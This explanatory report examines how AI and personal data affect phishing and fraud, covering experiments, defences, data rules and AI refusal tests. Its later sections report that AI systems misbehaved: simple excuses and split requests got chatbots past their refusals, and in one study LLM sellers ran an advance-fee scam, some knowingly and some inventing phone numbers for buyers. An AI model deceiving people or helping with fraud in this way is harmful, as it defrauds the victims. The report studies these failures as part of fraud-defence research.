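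In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy the records of about 69,000 customers. The records included addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords. Coinbase said the criminals wanted the data to pose as the company and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The company expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on reimbursing customers and dealing with the breach.

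A thief can use an account balance to decide whom to call, and a recent transaction to sound like a genuine employee. A web search would find neither. The thieves got these details through bribes, so better AI research tools would have helped them little.

Criminals have also bought such data openly. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that Epsilon, a marketing company, would pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge. Its employees had sold data on more than 30 million Americans to people running frauds aimed largely at the elderly. These fraudsters sent mass mailings, such as false prize notices, so the data helped them choose recipients more than it helped them tailor each letter.

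These cases support the claim that personal details increase fraud, but they also suggest that criminals can already get the most valuable details. AI probably adds most when a fraudster has no list and has to build one from scattered public posts. A criminal who breaks into an email account could also use an LLM to sort through the messages. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that the criminal could learn the topics and style of the owner's conversations and pick the contacts who seem most susceptible. The paper presents this as feasible but does not test it, because its authors saw no ethical way to do so.

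### Two misleading statistics

Czybik and colleagues quote the security company Barracuda's finding that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If all the other breaches came from ordinary phishing emails, a spear-phishing email would be about 1,900 times as likely as an ordinary one to be linked to a breach. In experiments comparing tailored emails with generic ones, tailoring has usually raised success by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

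Most of the gap probably reflects who sends spear phishing and to whom. Attackers who research their targets tend to be more skilled, pick organizations with more to steal, and keep trying when the first email fails. They might have broken in with generic emails too, only less often. Adding an employee's job title to a mass mailing would not give an ordinary spammer those advantages. To measure the effect of personal details, researchers would have to assign comparable targets to comparable attackers and let only some of the attackers use personal information.

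*SoK* (2025), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, repeats an industry claim that phishing operations using AI reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional ones. Heiding and colleagues found the same percentages in groups of about 25 volunteers. If the claim comes from that experiment, it is a result from a few dozen people, not a measurement of real crime. The review also cites a finding that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That figure may indicate how often criminals use LLMs, but it doesn't show whether the emails contained personal details or fooled anyone.

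### Volume, language, impersonation and personal detail

AI can increase fraud in several ways that don't depend on knowing the victim, most clearly by increasing its volume. Writing all 4,010 tailored Braunschweig emails by hand at seven minutes each would have taken about 470 hours and cost $14,000, compared with $120 for the LLMs. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient.

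Better language seems to matter less, at least when the criminal already writes well. In the Braunschweig trial, the LLM's generic email did slightly better than the human-written one among staff with public information, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An LLM should help more when the criminal doesn't speak the victim's language, but the trial could not test that.

Only some impersonation scams depend on personal detail. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment can fool thousands of strangers without using any facts about them, while a cloned voice of someone's grandson works only on his grandparents. The FBI attributes over $5 million in 2025 losses to AI "distress" scams like the grandson call, a tiny part of the $893 million.

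To estimate roughly what personal detail could add, suppose that all the phishing behind the FBI's 2025 figures had been generic, and that tailoring it raised losses by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, in line with the Braunschweig clicks. Losses in the phishing category would rise by $110 million to $170 million, less than 1% of all reported losses. If the same factor also applied to business email compromise, the increase would be $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion, or 8% to 12%. The second range is probably too high, because criminals who redirect company payments already need to know who pays whom.

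Neither range includes investment fraud, which accounts for 41% of reported losses. The chatbot experiments provide only suggestive evidence about this type of fraud, such as the finding that investors changed their rankings more often when a chatbot used their profiles. If personal details make people even slightly more likely to pay into a fake investment, the added losses could exceed everything AI adds to losses from phishing emails.

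Defences would reduce all these figures, but filters may not reduce them by much. The Braunschweig team put its server on the university's list of approved senders so that its emails would arrive. In a separate test, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails. Recipients can also limit the damage by reporting suspicious messages, and a larger campaign is more likely to be reported. If each recipient has a 1% chance of reporting an email, a fraudster who writes to 100 people has about a 63% chance that somebody reports it.

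Newer models might also do better than the ones in these trials. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the Braunschweig emails came from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Current models are far better at searching the web and carrying out long tasks, but none of these trials measured how much that helps with fraud. If a current model matched the Braunschweig expert's 24.2% click rate at three cents an email, an extra click would cost about 16 cents instead of 67. If the fraudster then turned clicks into money at the median conversion rate, the profit from 1,000 emails would rise from about $300 to about $740.

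## Defences that act on the recipient, the message and the payment

A fraudster who has written a tailored email still has to get it past a filter, persuade someone to act on it, use what that person gives away and move the money out of reach. Defenders can interrupt the fraud at any of these steps. Accurate personal details help most when a human has to judge whether a message is genuine, so defences that don't depend on that judgement should work best against tailored messages.

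### Filters and LLM detectors

HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. It adds that even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails.

Tailored emails are harder to filter because each one is different and reads like ordinary correspondence. The Braunschweig university's filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test, but in discussing that result, Czybik and colleagues do not say whether the filter could also judge the sending server and the links. A real attacker's newly registered domain might have raised an alarm when the text did not. They also note that the invented sender names they reused across many emails could have been a reliable signal once someone noticed the campaign.

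An LLM can assess what the sender of a message is trying to achieve. Heiding and colleagues gave two models from 2024 the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails. They counted an email as flagged if the model rated it at least 50% likely to be suspicious. The row for invented people combines five sets of 50 emails.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
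| AI-written, sent to the study's participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Personal details did not make phishing emails harder for Claude to detect, and it did worst on ordinary phishing. When asked for its reasons, Claude often cited the sender's address, and accurate details about the reader cannot disguise a false address. This clue would be missing if a fraudster wrote from a colleague's hacked account.

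The result for legitimate emails is much less certain. The model raised no false alarms on 18 emails, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. At the hospital system, a rate of 1% would mean up to 150,000 false alarms a month among the 15 million emails that now get through. The 18 emails also came from the researchers' own inboxes, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would flag a real invitation from a stranger, which is what many tailored phishing emails imitate. The team estimates that screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, or $45,000 to $135,000 a month for those 15 million.

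How well a model detects phishing also depends on the question it is asked. In an earlier study, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested four emails of each kind. Claude recognized the malicious intent of one of the four GPT-written emails when asked what the email was for, and of all four when asked how suspicious it was. This makes sense, because a tailored invitation appears to have an innocent purpose. The later study found the same pattern with 20 emails, but one model, Mistral, also flagged many legitimate emails when asked about suspicion.

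A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if it adds a warning to an email instead of blocking it, because even the simple warning in the 2018 spoofing experiment reduced clicks.

### What training changes

Once an email reaches the inbox, personal details start to help it. When people rated 35 LLM-written emails for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, they found the more personalized ones less suspicious (a correlation of –0.49). Employers try to counter this with training, most often "embedded training", in which they send staff mock phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks.

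Three large field experiments compared trained staff with an untrained group:

| Experiment | Staff | Training | Result compared with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baillon and colleagues | 10,929 at a Dutch ministry | Three emails about phishing | 7 points fewer clicks, 6 points fewer passwords |
| Baillon and colleagues | The same | One mock phishing email, then an explanation | 9 points fewer clicks, 8 points fewer passwords |
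| Lain and colleagues | 14,000 at a company | A lesson after each click, over 15 months | More clicks |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 at a hospital system | A lesson after each click, over 8 months | 1.7 points fewer clicks |

In the most encouraging result, from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), sending staff one mock phishing email before the test cut the number of passwords they gave away by more than a third. In the untrained group, about a third of staff clicked on the test email and 22% gave away their password. Adding three informational emails to the mock phishing email brought no substantial further gain.

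The test was fairly easy for trained staff. It came 12 days after the last informational email and 40 days after the first mock email, which the test email resembled, so some people may have just recognized it. But one division posted a notice about the first mock email that untrained staff could also read, which probably made the training look less effective than it was.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer and harder test at UC San Diego Health. Staff were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Everyone received one mock phishing email a month for eight months. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about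 vacation policy.

Few people received much training, because only those who clicked saw a lesson, about 10% of recipients in a typical mailing. People spent less than 10 seconds on over half of the lessons and completed only 24% of all lessons. At the Dutch ministry, everyone in the trained groups got the emails whether or not they had made a mistake, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. But the hospital's compulsory annual course also reached most staff, and people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

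Interactive lessons might help. People who completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were given one but didn't complete it. With static pages, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues argue that the benefit of interactive lessons isn't only due to more careful people finishing them, because people who finished static lessons did no better. This is only partly convincing, because answering every question in an interactive lesson takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so it may select more careful people.

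The 14,000-person study, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), also used a static page. As Ho and colleagues summarize it, trained staff fell for later mock emails more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning that people who failed again would face consequences. Most of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

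*Breaking Bad Email Habits* offers a possible reason why lessons could backfire. It follows 19,341 university employees through 17 mock phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points remain, perhaps because people learned that clicking has no consequences. Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the lesson's effect cannot be separated from the click's. The remaining gap largely disappeared when the lesson page appealed to emotion or asked people to report suspicious emails, but this finding is tentative because there were only 17 campaigns, each with one page.

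### Training against tailored messages

None of these experiments tested whether training works less well when the email contains true personal details. The mock emails at the ministry and the hospital system could have been sent to almost any employee. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three mock emails to about 5,000 staff at an Israeli financial institution. They found that personalized phrasing drew more clicks, but Ho and colleagues point out that the study had no untrained control group.

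The closest recent evidence is the Braunschweig trial. All staff received training material a week before the emails began, and about one in ten still clicked on the LLM-tailored ones. Training is therefore not a complete defence, but because everyone received the material, the trial does not show how many would have clicked without it.

The content of the lesson probably matters. Teaching people to distrust generic greetings and clumsy wording does little against an email that greets them by name and describes their work accurately, and could even make that email more convincing. Teaching them to examine the request is more robust, because the fraudster has to ask for something however well the story fits. In the workplace survey by Francia and colleagues, about three-quarters of the comments on what an email asked people to do gave the request as a reason for suspicion, while a third of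 the comments on personal relevance gave that as a reason. Someone who never enters a password after following an emailed link is protected however much the sender knows about their work.

### Why a small gain may not protect an organization

The best argument for training is that small gains add up. At the hospital system, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points means about 340 fewer clicks each time an email goes to all staff. If every click does similar harm, such as a stolen password or the loss of an hour of an IT worker's time, that reduction could be worth the price of a cheap programme.

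But an attacker who wants to get into a network may need only one click. Suppose each recipient has a 10% chance of clicking and training lowers it to 8.3%. If the attacker writes to 20 people, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 88% to 82%. With 100 recipients, it stays above 99.9%. Repeated attempts also raise this chance. In the hospital trial, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

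Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different harms. Training makes more sense against frauds that take money from one person at a time than against break-ins, where limiting what one click can do helps more. Czybik and colleagues recommend dividing networks into separate parts and giving each account only the access its owner needs.

When staff report phishing, one alert employee can protect everyone else. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports detected phishing quickly, created little extra work and did not tail off over time. In Francia and colleagues' survey, tailored emails drew fewer reports. Tailoring also makes each report less useful, because the security team can't find the other emails by searching for the same text. It has to search for something they share, such as a sender, a domain or a link.

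### Sign-in that checks the website

The Indiana students who gave away their passwords overlooked a web address that plainly did not belong to their university. Phishing-resistant sign-in has a machine check the address instead. It uses a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer) or a passkey (a similar credential stored on a phone or laptop). When someone registers one with a website, the device creates a pair of linked codes. The website keeps the public code, and the owner's device keeps the private one. Signing in then takes four steps:

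1. The website sends a new random number.
2. The browser tells the device which web address is asking.
3. The device looks for a private code that belongs to that address and asks its owner to approve.
4. The device uses the private code to sign the number, and the website checks the signature with the public code.

On a fake site, the device finds no code for the address, so it has nothing to send. The fraudster cannot get around this by passing along the real site's number, because the browser still reports the fake address. A six-digit code sent by text lacks this protection, since a deceived person can type it into the fake page and the fraudster can enter it on the real one seconds later. A password manager offers partial protection. It fills in a password only at the right address, but its owner can still copy the password into the fake page by hand.

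Ho and colleagues recommend hardware keys and password managers, which do not depend on how convincing the email was, and say they are probably a better use of money than training. They did not test either, and they note that both can be awkward to use.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) provides some field evidence from more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. Extra checks that required the owner's device stopped over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing, even though these checks included weaker methods such as texted codes. But about half of the legitimate users who faced an extra check failed at first, although 97% got in soon afterwards.

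Strong sign-in does not help when the fraudster never needs the password. Someone who believes a supplier has changed banks will sign in properly and send the money to the fraudster. A fraudster can also phone the help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a key and ask for a replacement. The account is then only as secure as the help desk's identity checks.

### Questions that strangers can answer

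Many help desks and banks check identity by asking for personal facts, such as a date of birth, a former address or a recent transaction. A right answer is good evidence only while few impostors know it, and the same is true of a mention of the marine biologist's work in an email. If 95% of real customers and 5% of impostors can answer, a right answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 19. If a data leak raises the impostors' share to 80%, a right answer multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

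Adding more security questions helps less than one might expect, because a thief who has bought someone's personal details can usually answer several of them. Harder questions also shut out real customers who forget the answers. Unlike a password, a date of birth cannot be changed after a leak.

In the Google study, knowledge questions stopped as few as 10% of the hijacking attempts that began with phishing. Earlier, in May 2015, the US tax agency disclosed that thieves had used stolen personal data to get past the identity questions on its tax-records website in about 100,000 of some 200,000 attempts.

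A question can still expose an impostor if the answer has never been written down. In 2024 a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. This defence works between people who know each other, but a call centre has no such shared memories with its millions of customers.

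The same weakness affects customers who receive calls. A customer who tested one of the Coinbase thieves by asking for an account balance would have heard the right answer and felt reassured.

### Checks before the money moves

Calling back can work even when a fraudster knows everything in a supplier's contract, because that knowledge doesn't let the fraudster answer the supplier's phone. An employee who receives a message with new bank details for a supplier finds the supplier's number in an old contract or the company's own records, calls it and asks whether the change is real. The number must not come from the message, and the employee has to place the call, since a fraudster can fake an incoming number or a voice.

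The evidence for this control comes from cases, not experiments. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers before checking with head office and discovering the fraud. Checking before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The control would most obviously fail if staff skipped the call because they were busy or because the request appeared to come from a superior, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

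Confirmation of payee automates part of the check. The payer enters a name along with the account number, and the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match. The payer sees a match, a near match or a mismatch before deciding whether to pay. This should expose a fake builder's invoice that is perfect except for the account number, however much the criminal knows about the building work. It helps less when the fraudster has prepared an excuse for the mismatch, and it doesn't help when an investment scammer tells a victim to move money to a cryptocurrency account in the victim's own name.

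Britain's largest banks introduced the check in 2020. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that losses to authorized payment fraud, in which customers are tricked into sending the money themselves, rose from £421 million that year to £583 million in 2021, then fell to £451 million by 2024. Too much else changed over those years for the totals to show the check's effect. A fairer test would compare invoice fraud at banks that adopted the check early with that at banks that adopted it late.

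A delay gives people time to have second thoughts and banks time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Personal details do not directly make a delay less effective, but a scammer who has spent weeks building trust can coach the victim on what to tell the bank.

Large sums often remain within reach for a while after the victim has paid, which suggests that more time to intervene would be valuable. In 2023 the FBI tried to freeze payments in about 3,000 cases involving $758 million, and banks held $538 million, or 71%. The FBI takes on cases in which it still has a chance of catching the money, so 71% is not an estimate of what a delay would save across all fraud.

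### Who bears the loss

Banks can run these checks more easily than customers can, but they have less reason to do so if the customer bears the loss. Since 7 October 2024, British rules have required banks and other payment firms to reimburse people who were tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The receiving firm's share matters because that firm opened the account the criminal used and can watch for money that arrives and leaves within minutes.

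The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, so they do little about costly payment fraud against larger companies. They also exclude international transfers. A firm can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable. A convincing pretext full of true details makes gross negligence harder to prove, so tailoring strengthens the victim's claim.

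Critics of such rules worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund. Firms can deduct up to £100 from each claim to discourage this, although people have little reason to be careless with their savings when they must report the loss to the bank and wait days for a refund.

Compensation has improved. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules, reported that in the first three months victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, the largest banks returned 67%. The figures are not fully comparable because the 86% excludes cases that the rules do not cover.

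There is less evidence that the rules have reduced fraud. UK Finance reported that losses to authorized payment fraud were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and investment scams accounted for much of the increase. Losses might have risen further without the rules, and firms need time to improve their checks.

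## Limits on personal data and on AI systems

Governments and companies can also act before a fraudster writes the message, by making personal details scarcer or by restricting what AI systems will do with them. Such limits can at most remove the effect of those details. That effect is substantial for phishing, at about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails in the fairest comparison, but only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale for political argument.

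### Apple's tracking prompt and fraud complaints

On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before using the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies combine data about one person from many apps. Fewer than one in five users agreed. Nothing changed on Android phones, so researchers could compare areas with many iPhone users to areas with few.

Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, used phone location data to estimate the share of iPhone users in each US zip code, then tracked complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and credit companies. In the study's 2025 revision, each additional 10 percentage points of iPhone users was associated with a 6.1% fall in complaints after Apple's change, relative to other areas in the same county. Because complaints are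 rare, this amounts to about three fewer a month per million residents.

Several checks suggest that the data restrictions caused the fall. Complaints had followed similar trends in both kinds of area before the change. Complaints about mortgages and student loans, which rarely involve stolen data, showed no clear change afterwards. The team also studied Congress's 2017 repeal of privacy rules for internet providers. Complaints then rose in areas whose providers collected more data. This test is weaker, because the rules had never taken effect and the team measured data collection from app labels that Apple introduced only in 2020.

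The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Bian and colleagues allowed for differences between areas in income, education and similar traits, the estimate shrank by up to half. In a June 2023 version of the paper, they estimated that complaints fall by about 3% if 10% more people disallow tracking, but their 2025 estimate was up to 7.3%. If the 2025 estimate held for an average area, where 46% of people used iPhones, Apple's prompt would have prevented about a quarter of all complaints, which is hard to believe because it changed only one source of data among many.

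Fraudsters may also have switched from iPhone users to Android users, which would widen the gap between areas by more than it reduced fraud overall. The effect was largest where iPhones were most common, which is evidence against fraudsters switching targets within a neighbourhood but not against them switching to targets in another neighbourhood.

Many of these complaints also involve no manipulation. About half concern the three big credit bureaus, often over errors in a credit report. A thief who opens a credit card in a woman's name needs her details but doesn't have to persuade her of anything. In the FTC's wider database, which includes ordinary scams, complaints fell by only 1.1% for each 10-point increase in the share of iPhone users. The fall was 2.7% among complaints containing words such as "fraud", "identity" or "data breach", and close to zero among the rest.

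Bian and colleagues calculate from the FTC data that Apple's change, a single prompt, saved consumers about $274 million a year. The fall in complaints that reported a loss was not quite statistically significant, so the plausible range runs from a slight increase in losses to a saving of nearly $600 million. The calculation subtracts 17% for users who allowed tracking, although the 1.1% already reflects them. Without that subtraction, the saving would be about $330 million. Either figure is around 5% of the $6 billion in losses that consumers reported in 2021.

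### A few facts may be enough

Apple's change reduced the flow of detailed, up-to-date data, but a phisher needs much less. In the Braunschweig trial, people with small public profiles clicked on tailored emails as often as people with medium ones, so halving someone's public information might not protect them at all. Deletion would have to be nearly complete, which Czybik and colleagues consider infeasible for many universities and public bodies that have to publish names, roles and contact details.

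They recommend removing unnecessary details instead, especially ones that software can link to an email address. This could help because their own system gave extra weight to pages that contained the address. A contact form in place of the address would have made it harder for the system to match a staff page to a person. However, many work addresses contain the owner's name, so an attacker could often search for the name instead and accept some mistaken matches.

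A small extra cost per email could make tailoring unprofitable for a mass sender. Tailoring 1,000 emails yields about 45 extra clicks, which are worth $144, or about 14 cents per email, if fraudsters convert clicks at the median marketing rate. Tailoring would therefore stop being profitable if its cost rose about fivefold from the Braunschweig price of three cents per email.

A few dollars of research would hardly deter a fraudster pursuing one finance director, so making details harder to link should protect ordinary employees better than executives. A university could test this by removing addresses from a random half of its staff pages before its next round of mock phishing.

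### Data brokers and removal services

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, hold many details that people never published themselves. Since January 2026, California's Delete Act has let residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August. The law doesn't cover publicly available information or data that a company collected from its own customers, so a staff page or a shop's customer records would remain. In December 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying credit-reporting law to more brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

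Broker rules probably do more against targeting than against tailoring, since fraudsters mainly use lists like the ones Epsilon's employees sold to choose whom to write to. Some evidence suggests that restrictions make such data scarcer. Bian and colleagues found that dark-web prices for financial data and data from phones rose relative to other goods between 2020 and 2023. But they had prices from only two points in time, so something other than Apple's change could explain the rise.

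People can also pay a service to send deletion requests for them. Consumer Reports tested seven of these services in 2024 with volunteers whose details appeared on people-search sites. After four months, the services had removed about a third of the listings. The best service removed about two-thirds, slightly fewer than volunteers who sent the requests themselves. The test did not measure whether removing listings reduced scams. If a few facts are enough for a convincing pretext, removing two-thirds of the listings may make little difference.

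### Whether chatbots refuse

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse to help with fraud. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the criminal purpose was explicit, but simple excuses got around the refusals. Some refused a request in one session and granted it minutes later in another. The phishing researcher Fred Heiding then helped test nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

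The emails were written for an age group and used no facts about individuals. The reporters picked the nine most promising from several dozen, and no comparison group received emails written by people. The 11% is therefore evidence that chatbots could write usable phishing emails, but not that the emails were better than what criminals already had.

Refusals are also hard to apply to much of what scammers ask for, because their requests can look just like innocent ones. Three people who had escaped forced labour in scam compounds told Reuters that they had used ChatGPT to translate messages and answer victims' questions. A company may have a better chance of spotting a scam from the pattern of requests across an account, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Reuters that they look for scammers and ban them.

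Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results from the UK's AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They gave 14 LLMs sequences of 12 requests about romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft. An LLM grader rated 88.5% of the answers as refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% as ready to use or better. The models helped more when the team split a crime into innocent-looking requests. The low share of usable answers is only partly reassuring, because a criminal can keep asking until one answer is good enough.

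Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether LLMs would carry out a scam themselves. Ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions never called this a scam and did not try to get around safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid something in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%).

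| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
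| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Claude Opus was the seller, buyers paid in advance far less often than with Claude Sonnet or GPT, because Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery. Counting only refusals and warnings would miss this difference and make Opus look about as unsafe as the other two. In 133 conversations, the model acting as seller showed in its reasoning or messages that it had recognized a possible scam, but it took the money anyway.

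Since each model played both roles, some of the differences may come from how careful the buyers were. The buyers' instructions also specified what would persuade them to pay, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real people would pay.

The sellers knew nothing about the buyers at the start, and the details that mattered most were about the sellers. Guarded buyers wanted a full name, a phone number or some other sign of a real person before paying, and the most willing sellers made these up. Kimi gave guarded buyers an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyers paid in all 16.

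Companies seem able to strengthen their models' refusals when they choose to. Grok wrote phishing emails for Reuters in 2025, while a later version refused in all of Squire's conversations, although the tasks differed.

Stopping an LLM from tailoring phishing emails would remove a roughly 1.8-fold gain in clicks, but fraudsters could still send generic emails. Stopping it from holding the conversation could matter more, because the cost of human labour limits many scams. Running both sides of Squire's test cost only about 2.5 cents for each buyer who paid.

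### Models that anyone can download

A company can enforce its rules only on people who use its service, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, two open models retrained this way gave ready-to-use help in 22.5% of answers, four times the overall rate.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared how often models complied with harmful requests in different fields. The highest rate in each group was 85.7% for open-weight models and 40.4% for closed ones. Surveillance was one of the two fields in which closed models complied most often, at 9.4% on average. This matters because tailoring depends on finding facts about a person.

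The five models that mostly ran Squire's scam as written were all open-weight, but Muse Spark Open, which is also open-weight, often warned the buyer. However, its developer, Meta, cannot stop a criminal from removing that behavior or ban someone who runs the model on a private computer.

The Braunschweig phishing system used only small open models and wrote all its tailored emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor. No chatbot company could have blocked it, and because people already have copies of those models, restricting newer ones cannot remove the gain in clicks that the trial measured.

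### Control over an assistant's memory

Users can limit what some assistants remember. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations but allowed users to turn off memory, delete individual memories or hold a temporary chat that created no memories.

These settings help protect privacy, because a thief or an advertiser cannot exploit facts that the company no longer has. There is less reason to expect them to keep people from trusting a chatbot too much. In the five-day trial, people felt about as close to a chatbot that forgot them as to one that remembered them. A sense of control may even make people more receptive. Facebook users became nearly twice as likely to click on personalized ads after they got more control over their information.

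### What AI companies count as dangerous persuasion

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and explain how they will respond if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would address it through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The revised framework covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

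Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company later published the experiments with human participants by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, which covered public policy, finance and health.

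OpenAI's decision is defensible if the question is only what personal details add. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $20.9 billion, well below the level OpenAI defines as severe harm, and tailored phishing would account for only part of any increase. A 0.43-point shift in opinion is also far from catastrophic, though it might matter in a very close election.

The decision is harder to defend for persuasion as a whole. The strongest models needed little information about the listener to move political opinions by 9 to 12 points. DeepMind's experiments could show whether newer models have a larger effect on people. But its framework does not define "substantially" with a number, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect would cross the threshold.

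Both companies have also tested whether a model can talk another party into giving up money. As Squire points out, these tests measure how persuasive a model is, not whether it would agree to run a scam. A company needs to know both, since a very persuasive model that refuses to defraud people may be safer than a less persuasive one that agrees.

### European rules on manipulation and political ads

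The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. In either case, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

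The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers personal details that researchers can hardly study ethically. A lender would probably break it by using a chatbot that looked for signs of desperation over debt and then pushed a ruinous loan. Grief and loneliness fit the listed vulnerabilities less well, although exploiting them might still count as a manipulative technique. Regulators may struggle to prove violations, because they would have to show that the chatbot distorted the borrower's behaviour, not merely that it had information about the debt.

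The ban adds little protection against ordinary fraud, which was already a crime. It could matter more for legitimate companies, because regulators can find them and they have assets to lose. Reuters reports that American laws on AI-assisted fraud generally punish the scammer, not the company that supplied the AI system.

Another EU regulation has restricted the targeting of online political ads since October 2025. Advertisers can use personal data to target people only if the data came from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply.

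In terms of opinion change alone, these rules address a small effect. They may make advertisers somewhat less persuasive, since knowing a reader's politics can help them choose a message. There are other good reasons for the rules, including privacy and the public's interest in seeing what campaigns tell different groups. But a campaign using AI to change minds could comply fully by offering everyone the same chatbot, and the British evidence suggests it would lose only about half a point of persuasion.
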